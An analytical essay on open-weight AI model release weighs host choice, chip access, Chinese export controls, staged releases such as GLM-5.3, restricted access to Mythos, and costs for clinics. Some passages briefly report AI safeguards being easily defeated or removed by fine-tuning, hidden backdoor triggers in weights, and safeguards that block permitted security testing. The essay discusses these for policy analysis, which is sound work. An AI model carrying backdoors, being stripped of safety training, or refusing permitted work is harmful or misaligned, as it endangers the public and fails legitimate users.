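People who never download a model can still gain from its publication, because they can change hosts. Alderson writes in *Open weights are quietly closing up* that dozens of companies run open models, generally for less than a tenth of the frontier price per token. He compares open models to generic medicines. A drug company can charge more than the generic price only for something better, and the possibility that patients will switch limits its prices even if few do. The comparison is weaker for models like Kimi K3, whose licence limits competition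 between hosts.

Being able to change hosts also protects the work of adapting a model. A health ministry that fine-tunes an open model on its own guidelines can take the result to another host. If it fine-tunes a closed model through the developer's service, the result normally stays there, and the ministry would have to start again if it switched companies.

Researchers who hold a model's weights can look inside it and test it knowing that nobody has changed it in the meantime. *Fable's Return and Fallout* mentions that Fable 5 originally gave degraded answers to questions about building powerful AI models. Anyone who used the service to measure the model's skill at AI research would also have measured Anthropic's restrictions. But KrASIA notes that weights published without the training data leave room for worries about hidden biases or "backdoors", meaning behaviour that a secret trigger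 sets off.

### Who controls the chips

Someone who has a model's weights but rents the chips to run it needs the cloud company's permission instead of the developer's. This is usually an improvement, because many companies rent out similar chips, while only the developer can license a closed model. But a government can also give orders to cloud companies, and nearly all of them buy their best chips from the same few makers.

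Downloadable weights do little to solve a shortage of chips, as China's experience shows. Chinese companies publish the best open models, yet DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only 5% of America's compute and was two years behind as a result. He also said it takes four Huawei chips to match one from NVIDIA. In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, Cheung and Wang (2026) interpret China's support for open weights partly as a way to make up for the shortage, since developers around the world improve the models and Chinese chipmakers can tune their products to them.

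Holding the weights also gives little protection against one's own government. Under the ban on Chinese open models that US officials were considering in July, a law-abiding American company would have had to stop using Kimi K3, even though it still had a copy.

### Using a model without being able to build its successor

In 2016, when OpenAI planned to be open, some critics feared that anyone with a published model could become a leading laboratory. Scott Alexander recalls on Astral Codex Ten that he shared this fear before it was clear how much compute training would take. Today people can use an open model but cannot improve on it the way a frontier laboratory could.

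Sunbird could adapt Qwen in eight hours on eight H200s. Training the largest Chinese models takes about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, according to Epoch AI estimates cited in ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). At a realistic training rate of 400 trillion operations a second per H200, the same eight chips would take about 200 years to do that training.

Small models can depend on larger ones that their users don't have. Fortune (2026) reports that Meta distilled Muse Glimmer from Muse Spark, its larger proprietary model. A university with a copy of Glimmer can fine-tune it but can't repeat that distillation without Spark's outputs. It could distil a different open model instead, if it had the chips and someone had published a good enough one.

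Downloaded weights work as well as they did on the first day, but their owner may fall behind others who have newer models. This may not matter to a clinic writing leaflets, but it probably will to a software company whose rivals use the latest closed models. That company's prospects depend on which weights developers publish next. Singapore's national AI programme is in a similar position, because it built a recent model on Alibaba's Qwen.

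### Developers that hold models back

Several important publishers of weights withheld strong models in 2026. Meta had been the best-known American supporter of open models, but in April it introduced Muse Spark as a closed model, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026). In August it published Muse Glimmer and said it planned to release the weights of a version of Spark within weeks, according to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* (2026).

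Alibaba offered its strongest Qwen 3.6 model only through its own service, then published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, and then kept Qwen4-Max closed. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) thinks the most likely reason for keeping the Qwen 3.6 model closed was commercial. Alibaba is a large cloud company that can serve many users itself and sell them other services.

On 3 December DeepSeek set out when it might withhold a model for safety. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes a policy that requires separate approvals for hosted access and for publication. DeepSeek will compare each model with the strongest open model and the leading closed ones on four dangers: cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, manipulation, and loss of human control. The rules become stricter as a model gets stronger:

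| The model's ability in an area of danger | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|
| Below the strongest open model | Standard procedure |
| At least equal to the strongest open model, but below the leading closed ones | Measures to reduce the risk, tests without external safeguards, and approval by an ethics committee |
| At least equal to the leading closed models | Also a documented margin of safety below the company's limits |

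Liang had promised earlier in the year to open even the most powerful models, according to *DeepSeek передумала быть открытой?* in the Russian newspaper Argumenty i Fakty. The new policy does not close any existing model, and DeepSeek says it remains committed to open weights. But the policy makes publication least certain for the models that would give downloaders the same capabilities as users of the best closed models. The newspaper points out that ordinary users of DeepSeek's website would hardly notice if the company withheld a model's weights, while the many Russian companies that build on Chinese models would have fewer to choose from.

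### What China's draft export controls exempt

The Chinese government could also stop new releases, even if the companies want to continue them. On 16 October it proposed requiring licences to export the weights and unpublished core technology of large models that used at least 10²⁶ operations in training, have at least two trillion weights, or rank in the world's top ten. ChinaTalk found that no released Chinese model had reached the training threshold by 20 October, but four had reached the size threshold, including Kimi K3. The ranking criterion is vague because rankings disagree and a model might qualify on a single measure, such as training efficiency.

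China's draft export controls exempt technology that is already public through open releases or academic papers, a ministry spokesperson said in the state newspaper Global Times (*China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*). The published weights of Kimi K3 would therefore stay outside the controls. The ministry promises automatic licences for new open-source work, so a company could export it after registering the export. Access through websites, apps and programming interfaces would also be exempt, according to Shivam (2026), *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*.

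If the ministry keeps its promise, the rules may change little for people who download models. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, when a temporary requirement to register exports was already in force. But a government can stop granting even automatic licences. If Beijing did so for the strongest models, foreigners could still use them as hosted services but could not get their own copies. They would then depend on a Chinese provider, as Fable 5's users depended on Anthropic.

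Webster expects Chinese officials to curb releases only when they see risks that they cannot reduce and that outweigh the economic and reputational benefits. So far they have let the releases continue, but Meinhardt and Nong warned in *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) that the Chinese state's continued support for open weights was not guaranteed.

### Sovereignty and the interests behind it

Governments usually discuss this dependence as a matter of sovereignty. Cheung and Wang report that, according to Chinese legal scholars, a state that relies on a foreign closed model sends its data abroad, cannot oversee the system, and can be cut off by the owner. In their view, a domestic closed model keeps the data at home and allows oversight, but its owner can still cut the state off. Only a state that has the weights, they argue, can run the model offline and fine-tune it on secret data without fear of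 losing access.

This is a good argument for having a model's weights, but some parties can get them without publication. A powerful government could buy a private copy or compel a domestic company to hand one over. A small country, or the clinic in Kampala, lacks that bargaining power and can get a strong model's weights only if somebody publishes them. The argument therefore supports publication best when made on behalf of weaker parties.

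Those parties may exchange one dependence for another. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor whom Cheung and Wang quote, argues that countries that adopt China's open models will "naturally accept" its technical standards and governance rules. He considers this a more persuasive way to export rules than promoting the rules alone. A country can use a Chinese model without accepting Chinese rules, but this becomes harder once its engineers, software and upgrades all depend on the same supplier.

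Companies that publish weights have commercial reasons to talk about sovereignty. In the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026), Hrant Kostanyan compares closed models to renting and open ones to owning, and urges countries to prioritise open-weight models of their own. He works for Reflection, an American company that develops such models and signed the July letter. Li Zixuan of Z.ai said that publishing models made the company famous and brought in business, and that Americans would not have accepted a hosted service alone from a Chinese company.

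The June order largely confirmed the warning about being cut off, and these interests don't refute it. But they make it unwise to count on a supply of new models, because a company that publishes weights to become known may stop once it is well known. Kostanyan's comparison also makes ownership sound more complete than it is. Owning a model is like owning a machine whose fuel comes from a few suppliers and whose next version only the manufacturer can build.

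### Permission and means

| What goes wrong | Closed model | Open model at a host | Open model on one's own machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer withdraws or changes the model | The user loses it or accepts the change | Another host may keep the old version | Nothing changes |
| The provider closes the account | The user loses the model | The user can try another host | Not applicable |
| Safeguards block legitimate work | The user must ask for an exception | Another host may allow it | The owner can remove them |
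| Chips become scarce | Prices may rise | Prices may rise | The existing machine still works, but adding another costs more |
| The user's own government bans the model | The user must stop | The user must stop | The user must stop |
| The developer keeps its next model closed | The user may get it, on the developer's terms | The user keeps the old model | The user keeps the old model |

Publishing weights reduces one kind of inequality, in which some people depend on a provider's permission and on the government that can overrule the provider. People without chips also benefit if they can pay one of several independent hosts. But people still have very unequal means to run models and, above all, to build better ones. The clinic in Kampala would be safer from an order like the one in June if it used a hosted open model, but it would still have to pay the host and would have no say in whether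 DeepSeek or Alibaba published the next one.

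## Choosing a form of release when safety and fair access conflict

The price of running a large model keeps a clinic in Kampala from using it and a lone teenager from misusing it, but it doesn't stop a criminal gang. Publishing the weights of an expensive model can therefore be unsafe and still leave access unequal.

### Whom each barrier stops

Skill, like money, limits who can use open weights. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Nathan Lambert argued that critics of open weights were wrong to assume that downloading a model is enough, because people also need compute and software tools to use it well, according to 4o4-ai's *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*. This is reassuring about misuse by amateurs, but the clinic also lacks the compute and tools. The law firm Mishcon de Reya similarly argues in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*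 (2026) that withholding weights hinders weaker attackers but does very little against anyone who can train or steal a model.

| Barrier | Clinic | Amateur attacker | Well-funded attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| The price of a large machine | Stopped | Stopped | Not stopped |
| The skill to set up a model | Usually stopped | Often stopped | Not stopped |
| Cheap hosting without checks | Gets in | Gets in | Gets in |
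| Cheap hosting with identity checks and monitoring | Usually gets in | Often stopped | Sometimes stopped |
| Vetting of each organisation | Stopped unless someone approves it | Stopped | Stopped unless it steals or fakes an approved account |

Suppose 1,000 clinics and 100 criminals want to use a model. The price of a machine that can run it stops 990 of the clinics and 90 of the criminals. A free hosted service with identity checks stops 100 clinics and 70 criminals. Switching to the hosted service therefore lets in 890 more clinics and 20 more criminals. That is a good trade if the worst the criminals can do is send better spam, but a terrible one if any of them could start a pandemic.

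Identity checks work better than prices in this example because they stop a larger share of the criminals than of the clinics. Prices exclude people by wealth, which is a poor predictor of their intentions. But checks only work while the developer keeps the weights private. Once it publishes them, a criminal who fails the check can run the model through a careless hosting company or buy a machine to run it on.

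### Six options

| Option | Who gains | Who misses out | What the developer can undo | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate publication | People with chips, customers of independent hosts, and attackers | People who can't pay a host | Nothing that others have copied | The developer |
| Staged release | Testers and chosen partners first, then everyone above | Defenders who aren't partners, until the last stage | Everything before publication | The developer, sometimes after government tests |
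| Publishing smaller models only | People with modest equipment | People who need the strongest model on their own machines | Access to the large model, but not to the small one | The developer |
| Vetted access | Approved organisations, and users of any software they repair | Small or foreign organisations without connections | Nearly everything | The developer or a government |
| Subsidised hosted access | The users the funder chooses | People who are offline or need full control | Nearly everything | The funder and the host |
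| Publicly funded compute and hosting | Researchers, local developers and the public | People in countries that can't afford it | Access to the service, but not to any published weights it runs | A government or public institution |

These options can be combined. A developer might publish a small model, offer a large one through a subsidised service and let only approved organisations use the large model's hacking abilities. Developers can also vet who downloads a model. Aspen Digital, a policy programme, reports that Cisco used Hugging Face to release Antares, a family of small open-weight models that look for software flaws, for verified defenders. Copies may leak, as they did with Meta's LLaMA, so this approach suits a model that would do little harm if it leaked.

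Size is a poor measure of danger, so a developer that publishes only a smaller model as a compromise between safety and access still has to test it. Z.ai published GLM-5.3-Flash, which has 321 billion weights, alongside the full GLM-5.3, which has 753 billion. In Anthropic's test, the smaller model built a working browser attack for about $20. It had also been downloaded 441,348 times by 2 September, against 94,403 for the larger model, according to *GLM-5.3*, an article by the Italian firm noze. "Smaller" is also a vague term. *Beyond the Binary* found that some of the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face were about 400 times as large as others.

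### The GLM-5.3 delay

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on Friday 14 August 2026 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks. According to the model card, the model's hacking ability had "developed faster than we expected" during training. In the announcement, Z.ai said it was "taking a staged approach to release", in which selected security partners would first evaluate the model in controlled settings (quoted in Knight, 2026, *The Powerful Chinese AI Model Experts Warned About Is Here*). Axios reported that Z.ai also acknowledged it would lose control of the model once the weights were public.

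The delay was shorter than planned. According to noze, Z.ai published the weights on 25 August, eleven days after the announcement. The partners' head start may have been even shorter. Knight wrote on 18 August that the model was in limited release with trusted partners, but *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article written before the weights came out, lists subscriptions from $18 a month and an API, so paying customers seem to have had hosted access by then.

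There is little evidence that the delay achieved anything. The model card gives test scores but no findings from the safety review. If Z.ai used the time to strengthen the model's safeguards, it had little success, since Anthropic's researchers later got past them with simple techniques in most of their tests. Z.ai announced on the same day as the delay that its models had found more than 2,400 software flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, so the delay can't have contributed to that figure.

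Eleven days is also too short for most repairs. Aspen Digital reports that the median time to fully fix a flaw on the US government's list of known exploited flaws has risen from 32 days to 43. Even if a partner had found a flaw on the first day, the weights would probably have come out before most users had installed a fix. Fasano and colleagues note that the US government's own test of the model's hacking skills came out on 17 September, more than three weeks after the weights. By then the results could still warn defenders, but it was too late for them to affect the release. The joint British and American test of Kimi K3, by contrast, came out before the weights did.

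Nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by 6 October, but this doesn't show that the delay worked, because the same might have happened without it. Z.ai deserves some credit for testing before it published, and a precedent for pausing may be useful. But a delay should have a stated purpose, such as fixing specific flaws, and the developer should be willing to extend it if the work isn't finished.

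The licence added another safeguard, but it does little to keep the model from criminals. Companies that sell access to GLM-5.3 must pass a Z.ai security review only if they and their affiliates have more than $10 billion in revenue over twelve months. A cloud company that large probably already has a security team and rules against hacking, while small hosts that don't vet their customers are exempt. The condition may still be useful to Z.ai commercially.

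### What restricting Mythos achieved

Anthropic took a slower approach with Claude Mythos Preview, which it limited to the partners in Project Glasswing from early April. The first detailed results, which Aspen Digital summarises, came out on 22 May. Besides the flaws that partners had found in their own software, a scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects gave these results:

| Stage | Number of flaws |
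|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 |
| Serious flaws confirmed | 1,587 |
| Serious flaws reported to the people who maintain the software | About 530 |
| Flaws repaired | 75 |

The maintainers had fixed about 14% of the serious flaws reported to them. Several asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't write fixes fast enough. Anthropic didn't publish the underlying data, so outsiders can't check how serious the flaws were.

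Aspen Digital concludes that governments should put less effort into restricting models and more into equipping defenders. It is right that defenders need help, and it adds that handing out models without people to check the results would only produce noise. But slow repairs also strengthen the case for the restriction, because they make a head start for defenders more valuable. If Anthropic had published Mythos Preview in April, attackers could have used it to look for the same flaws, and about 455 of the reported flaws were still unrepaired in late May.

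The restriction gave defenders less than five months before Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which came close to Mythos Preview in some of Anthropic's tests. A typical repair takes 43 days, less than a third of that time. The May figures are too early to show how many flaws defenders had repaired by late August, so it is unclear how much of the time they used.

The restriction may also have withheld less from attackers than it seemed to. Aspen Digital reports that the security researcher Niels Provos used Claude models that anyone could buy to reproduce the kind of findings Mythos made. He ran them in a "harness", software that lets a model use tools and remember its earlier work. A skilled attacker could have built one too, so the restriction mainly slowed down people who needed the model to do the whole job.

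### Whether gatekeepers can be fair

Somebody has to choose who gets vetted access, and critics expect the choice to favour the chooser's customers and country. There is some evidence for this, since only some American organisations got Mythos 5 at first when the US government let it return after the June order. Companies that publish weights can be gatekeepers too, as Z.ai was when it picked its own security partners.

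Critics also suspect commercial motives. According to a source cited by Lawfare and described by Axios as close to the Trump administration, leading AI laboratories or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months. *When Guardrails Go Wrong* argues that this lobbying has increased as open models have caught up. A single anonymous source is weak evidence, and Anthropic says it has never advocated a ban. But rules short of a ban could also prompt this suspicion. Mishcon de Reya points out that a rich laboratory can absorb the cost of mandatory testing more easily than a small open-source team. Anthropic proposes exempting smaller developers. Mishcon de Reya considers this the right structure but doesn't want AI companies to set the thresholds alone.

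Gatekeepers can also block legitimate users for reasons unrelated to politics. Mishcon de Reya writes that companies' safeguards regularly block security testers even when they have written permission from the owner of the system they are testing, and that running open weights locally is the only reliable way to do such work. The firm would prefer different levels of access, with real accountability for those who get more.

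One reply to the objection is that people without access to a model can still benefit from its use. If an approved company uses Mythos to repair a web browser, the clinic in Kampala gets the repair with its next update. An unequal list of approved users is harder to defend when those users compete with outsiders, for example to win contracts.

The other reply is that an unfair list can be corrected. A developer can publish its criteria, give reasons for refusals, let an outside body hear appeals, and reserve places for hospitals and software maintainers in poorer countries. This takes time and money, and a company or government may not want to do it. But if the alternative is to publish a model that could cause a catastrophe, improving the list makes more sense than abolishing it. When publication would add little risk, there is no good reason to have a list.

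### Three proposals

*Beyond the Binary*, a paper from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, proposes that developers should need more evidence of safety to publish more dangerous models. Under its proposal, they should open a model only when there is credible evidence that they can effectively mitigate the risks. This rule would allow the release of a translation model and would probably have prevented the release of GLM-5.3, whose safeguards were easy to defeat. It also puts the burden of proof on the developer, which is sensible because a mistaken release can't be undone.

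For a model with dangerous abilities, though, the standard may amount to a ban. People can fine-tune away a published model's safeguards, and *Beyond the Binary* notes that well-meaning users can even weaken them by accident. A developer could then meet the standard only by leaving the ability out of the model or by showing that defences elsewhere were good enough. That may be the right result, but supporters of tiers should acknowledge that their standard could have this effect. The rule also needs wide agreement because, as *Beyond the Binary* observes, one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. Even with a perfect rule about publication, the clinic would still need someone to provide the models that developers withhold.

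Tan and colleagues start with the clinic's need for access. Their proposal for "public AI" calls for public money for running and adapting models as well as training them, competitive models that everyone can build with and use, hosting by institutions that answer to the public, and commitments by companies to openness, safety and community control. They acknowledge that open models are often less safe than closed ones, because safety work needs steady funding that volunteers can't provide.

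A public host could check its users and refuse to help with attacks, but if it ran published weights, attackers could avoid it by running the weights elsewhere. It could instead license a closed model, which would keep dangerous weights private but make the host depend on the company that owned them. Public hosting therefore improves access a lot but safety fairly little, unless developers see it as a way to reach the people they want to help without publishing a dangerous model.

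The money could also be spent on the wrong things. Tan and colleagues report that European countries built separate models for their own languages and divided public resources among so many projects that none had enough compute for a frontier model. European projects are now moving towards shared multilingual models. A country that mainly wants to give its clinics access would probably do better to host and adapt an existing model than to train a new one.

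Gomes argues that restricting open models without offering a supervised alternative may move the danger instead of reducing it. People who can't get a model legally will turn to smuggled chips, foreign hosts or unofficial copies, where nobody can see what they do. As evidence he cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of NVIDIA chips in about seven months, and a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders in which 69% suspected or knew that employees were using forbidden AI tools.

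Both examples show that people evade restrictions, but neither shows that restrictions increase harm. The smugglers evaded controls on chips, not weights. Office workers who secretly use a chatbot may leak company data, but they are unlikely to become hackers. A clinic that moves to a foreign host loses some privacy and legal protection but doesn't endanger anyone else. The restriction would reduce safety only if the attackers who escape supervision did more harm than it prevents, and Gomes doesn't show that they do.

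He is more persuasive about alternatives. He expects that monitored cloud services with subsidised access would keep more users where someone can check for abuse, and that those who left would mostly be people who want to avoid supervision. This would serve the clinic without publishing a dangerous model. He also warns that closed models need care. He cites an experiment in which Qi and colleagues broke the safety training of a closed OpenAI model with ten examples, for less than 20 cents, though they did it through the company's own fine-tuning service, which OpenAI can at least tighten.

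Gomes prefers to publish weights widely and put the controls in the chips. Special hardware would record or limit what people run, and an international body somewhat like the UN's nuclear inspectorate would oversee it. If this worked, it would ease the conflict more than either of the other proposals. But millions of existing chips have no such controls, small models run on gaming cards, and governments could use the records to spy on their citizens. Gomes acknowledges that old hardware and civil liberties are problems. Until somebody solves them, the plan can't justify publishing a dangerous model.

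### A million dollars for clinics

Suppose a foundation has $1 million to give clinics three years of access to GLM-5.3. Each clinic runs 500 jobs a month, and in each job the model reads 100,000 tokens and writes 10,000. At Z.ai's prices of $1.40 per million tokens read and $4.40 per million written, a job costs 18.4 cents. Each clinic's use would cost $92 a month, or $3,312 over the three years, so the foundation could pay for 301 clinics.

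It could instead buy two servers with eight H200s each. At the prices given earlier, these would cost about $849,000 over three years, including space and power. That leaves $151,000, or about $50,000 a year, to pay someone to look after them. The servers cost the same however many clinics use them, so they are cheaper than hosted tokens only if they serve more than about 300 clinics.

Two servers would struggle to do that. With fifty people using it at once, a server writes roughly 1,750 tokens a second, so each job takes nearly six seconds of server time, plus two or three to read the text. For 300 clinics, each server would have to handle almost 3,500 jobs every working day, which would take nearly eight hours. The servers would therefore reach capacity at about the point where they became worth their cost. The foundation could serve more clinics if the clinics left long jobs to run overnight.

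| Clinics served for three years | Two servers | Hosted GLM-5.3 | Hosted DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $1,000,000 | $331,000 | $38,000 |
| 300 | $1,000,000 | $994,000 | $113,000 |
| 1,000 | Not enough capacity in working hours | $3.3 million | $378,000 |

The choice of model matters far more than whether to buy or rent machines. If V4.1 Flash is good enough for the work, the million dollars would cover about 2,600 clinics. Better still, the foundation could serve 1,000 clinics and spend the remaining $622,000 on connections, training and translation. It should buy machines only if the clinics have a lot of overnight work or must keep patient records under the foundation's control.

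Suppose the model can also help people carry out serious attacks, as GLM-5.3 can to some extent. If its weights are already public, the foundation adds little risk by running it for clinics. A free service that anyone could use anonymously would add more, because it would also reach amateurs who couldn't run the model themselves. Checks and monitoring would remove most of that added risk. If they cost $100,000 plus $500 per clinic, the foundation could pay for 236 clinics instead of 301, but it could avoid losing those 65 clinics by choosing a cheaper model.

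The decision is harder if the weights are still private and the developer is considering publishing them for the clinics' sake. Suppose it charges $1.20 per job, as Anthropic does for Claude Fable 5.2. The foundation's million dollars would then cover only 46 clinics. If publication let hosts compete and lowered the price to 18.4 cents, the foundation could serve 301. Withholding the weights would deprive 255 clinics of the model, and people who favour withholding them should admit this.

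But those clinics could still use V4.1 Flash and would lose only what the better model adds to their work. That is probably very little for patient leaflets, but it could be a lot for difficult diagnoses. If it is, the foundation should ask the developer to sell clinics hosted access at a discount, because the obstacle is the developer's price and publishing a dangerous model would be a reckless way to lower it. If the developer charged 18.4 cents and the foundation paid for the same checks as before, 236 clinics would get the model and the weights would stay private.

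Hosted access would leave the clinics exposed to a shutdown like the one in June. The foundation could reduce this risk cheaply by putting a small open model, such as the compressed Qwen3.8-27B, on each clinic's computer. It would be slower and less capable than the hosted model, but nobody could switch it off.

### A checklist

1. Name the people the release is supposed to help, and find out what they lack. It may be money, equipment, skill, language support, permission or control.
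2. Name the worst plausible misuse, and who could commit it with this model but not with what they already have. Compare the model with last year's open models as well as the latest ones.
3. Before publishing, have outsiders test the model without its safeguards. Give them enough time, and be ready to change the plan.
4. If the added risk is low, publish the weights. Then look for money to provide whatever the intended users still lack.
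5. If it is high, keep the weights private, and see whether a weaker open model or a subsidised hosted service would meet most of the need.
6. If only some people get access, publish the criteria and offer an appeal. Say what has to happen before the restriction ends.
7. Review the decision whenever somebody publishes a comparable model, because the restriction may no longer protect anyone.

People who don't check who can use a model's weights often cite equity to justify a release that only large firms can use. A developer that publishes a 2.8-trillion-weight model "for everyone" should be able to name a hosting service that ordinary people can afford. Safety is cited for restrictions that don't improve it when people fail to check what a restriction would prevent. For example, they may withhold a model that is no more dangerous than one anyone can already download.

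Another common mistake is to compare publication with no access at all, when the clinic could have had a hosted service. Opponents of publication make the opposite mistake when they assume a hosted service will appear, even though nobody has offered to pay for one.
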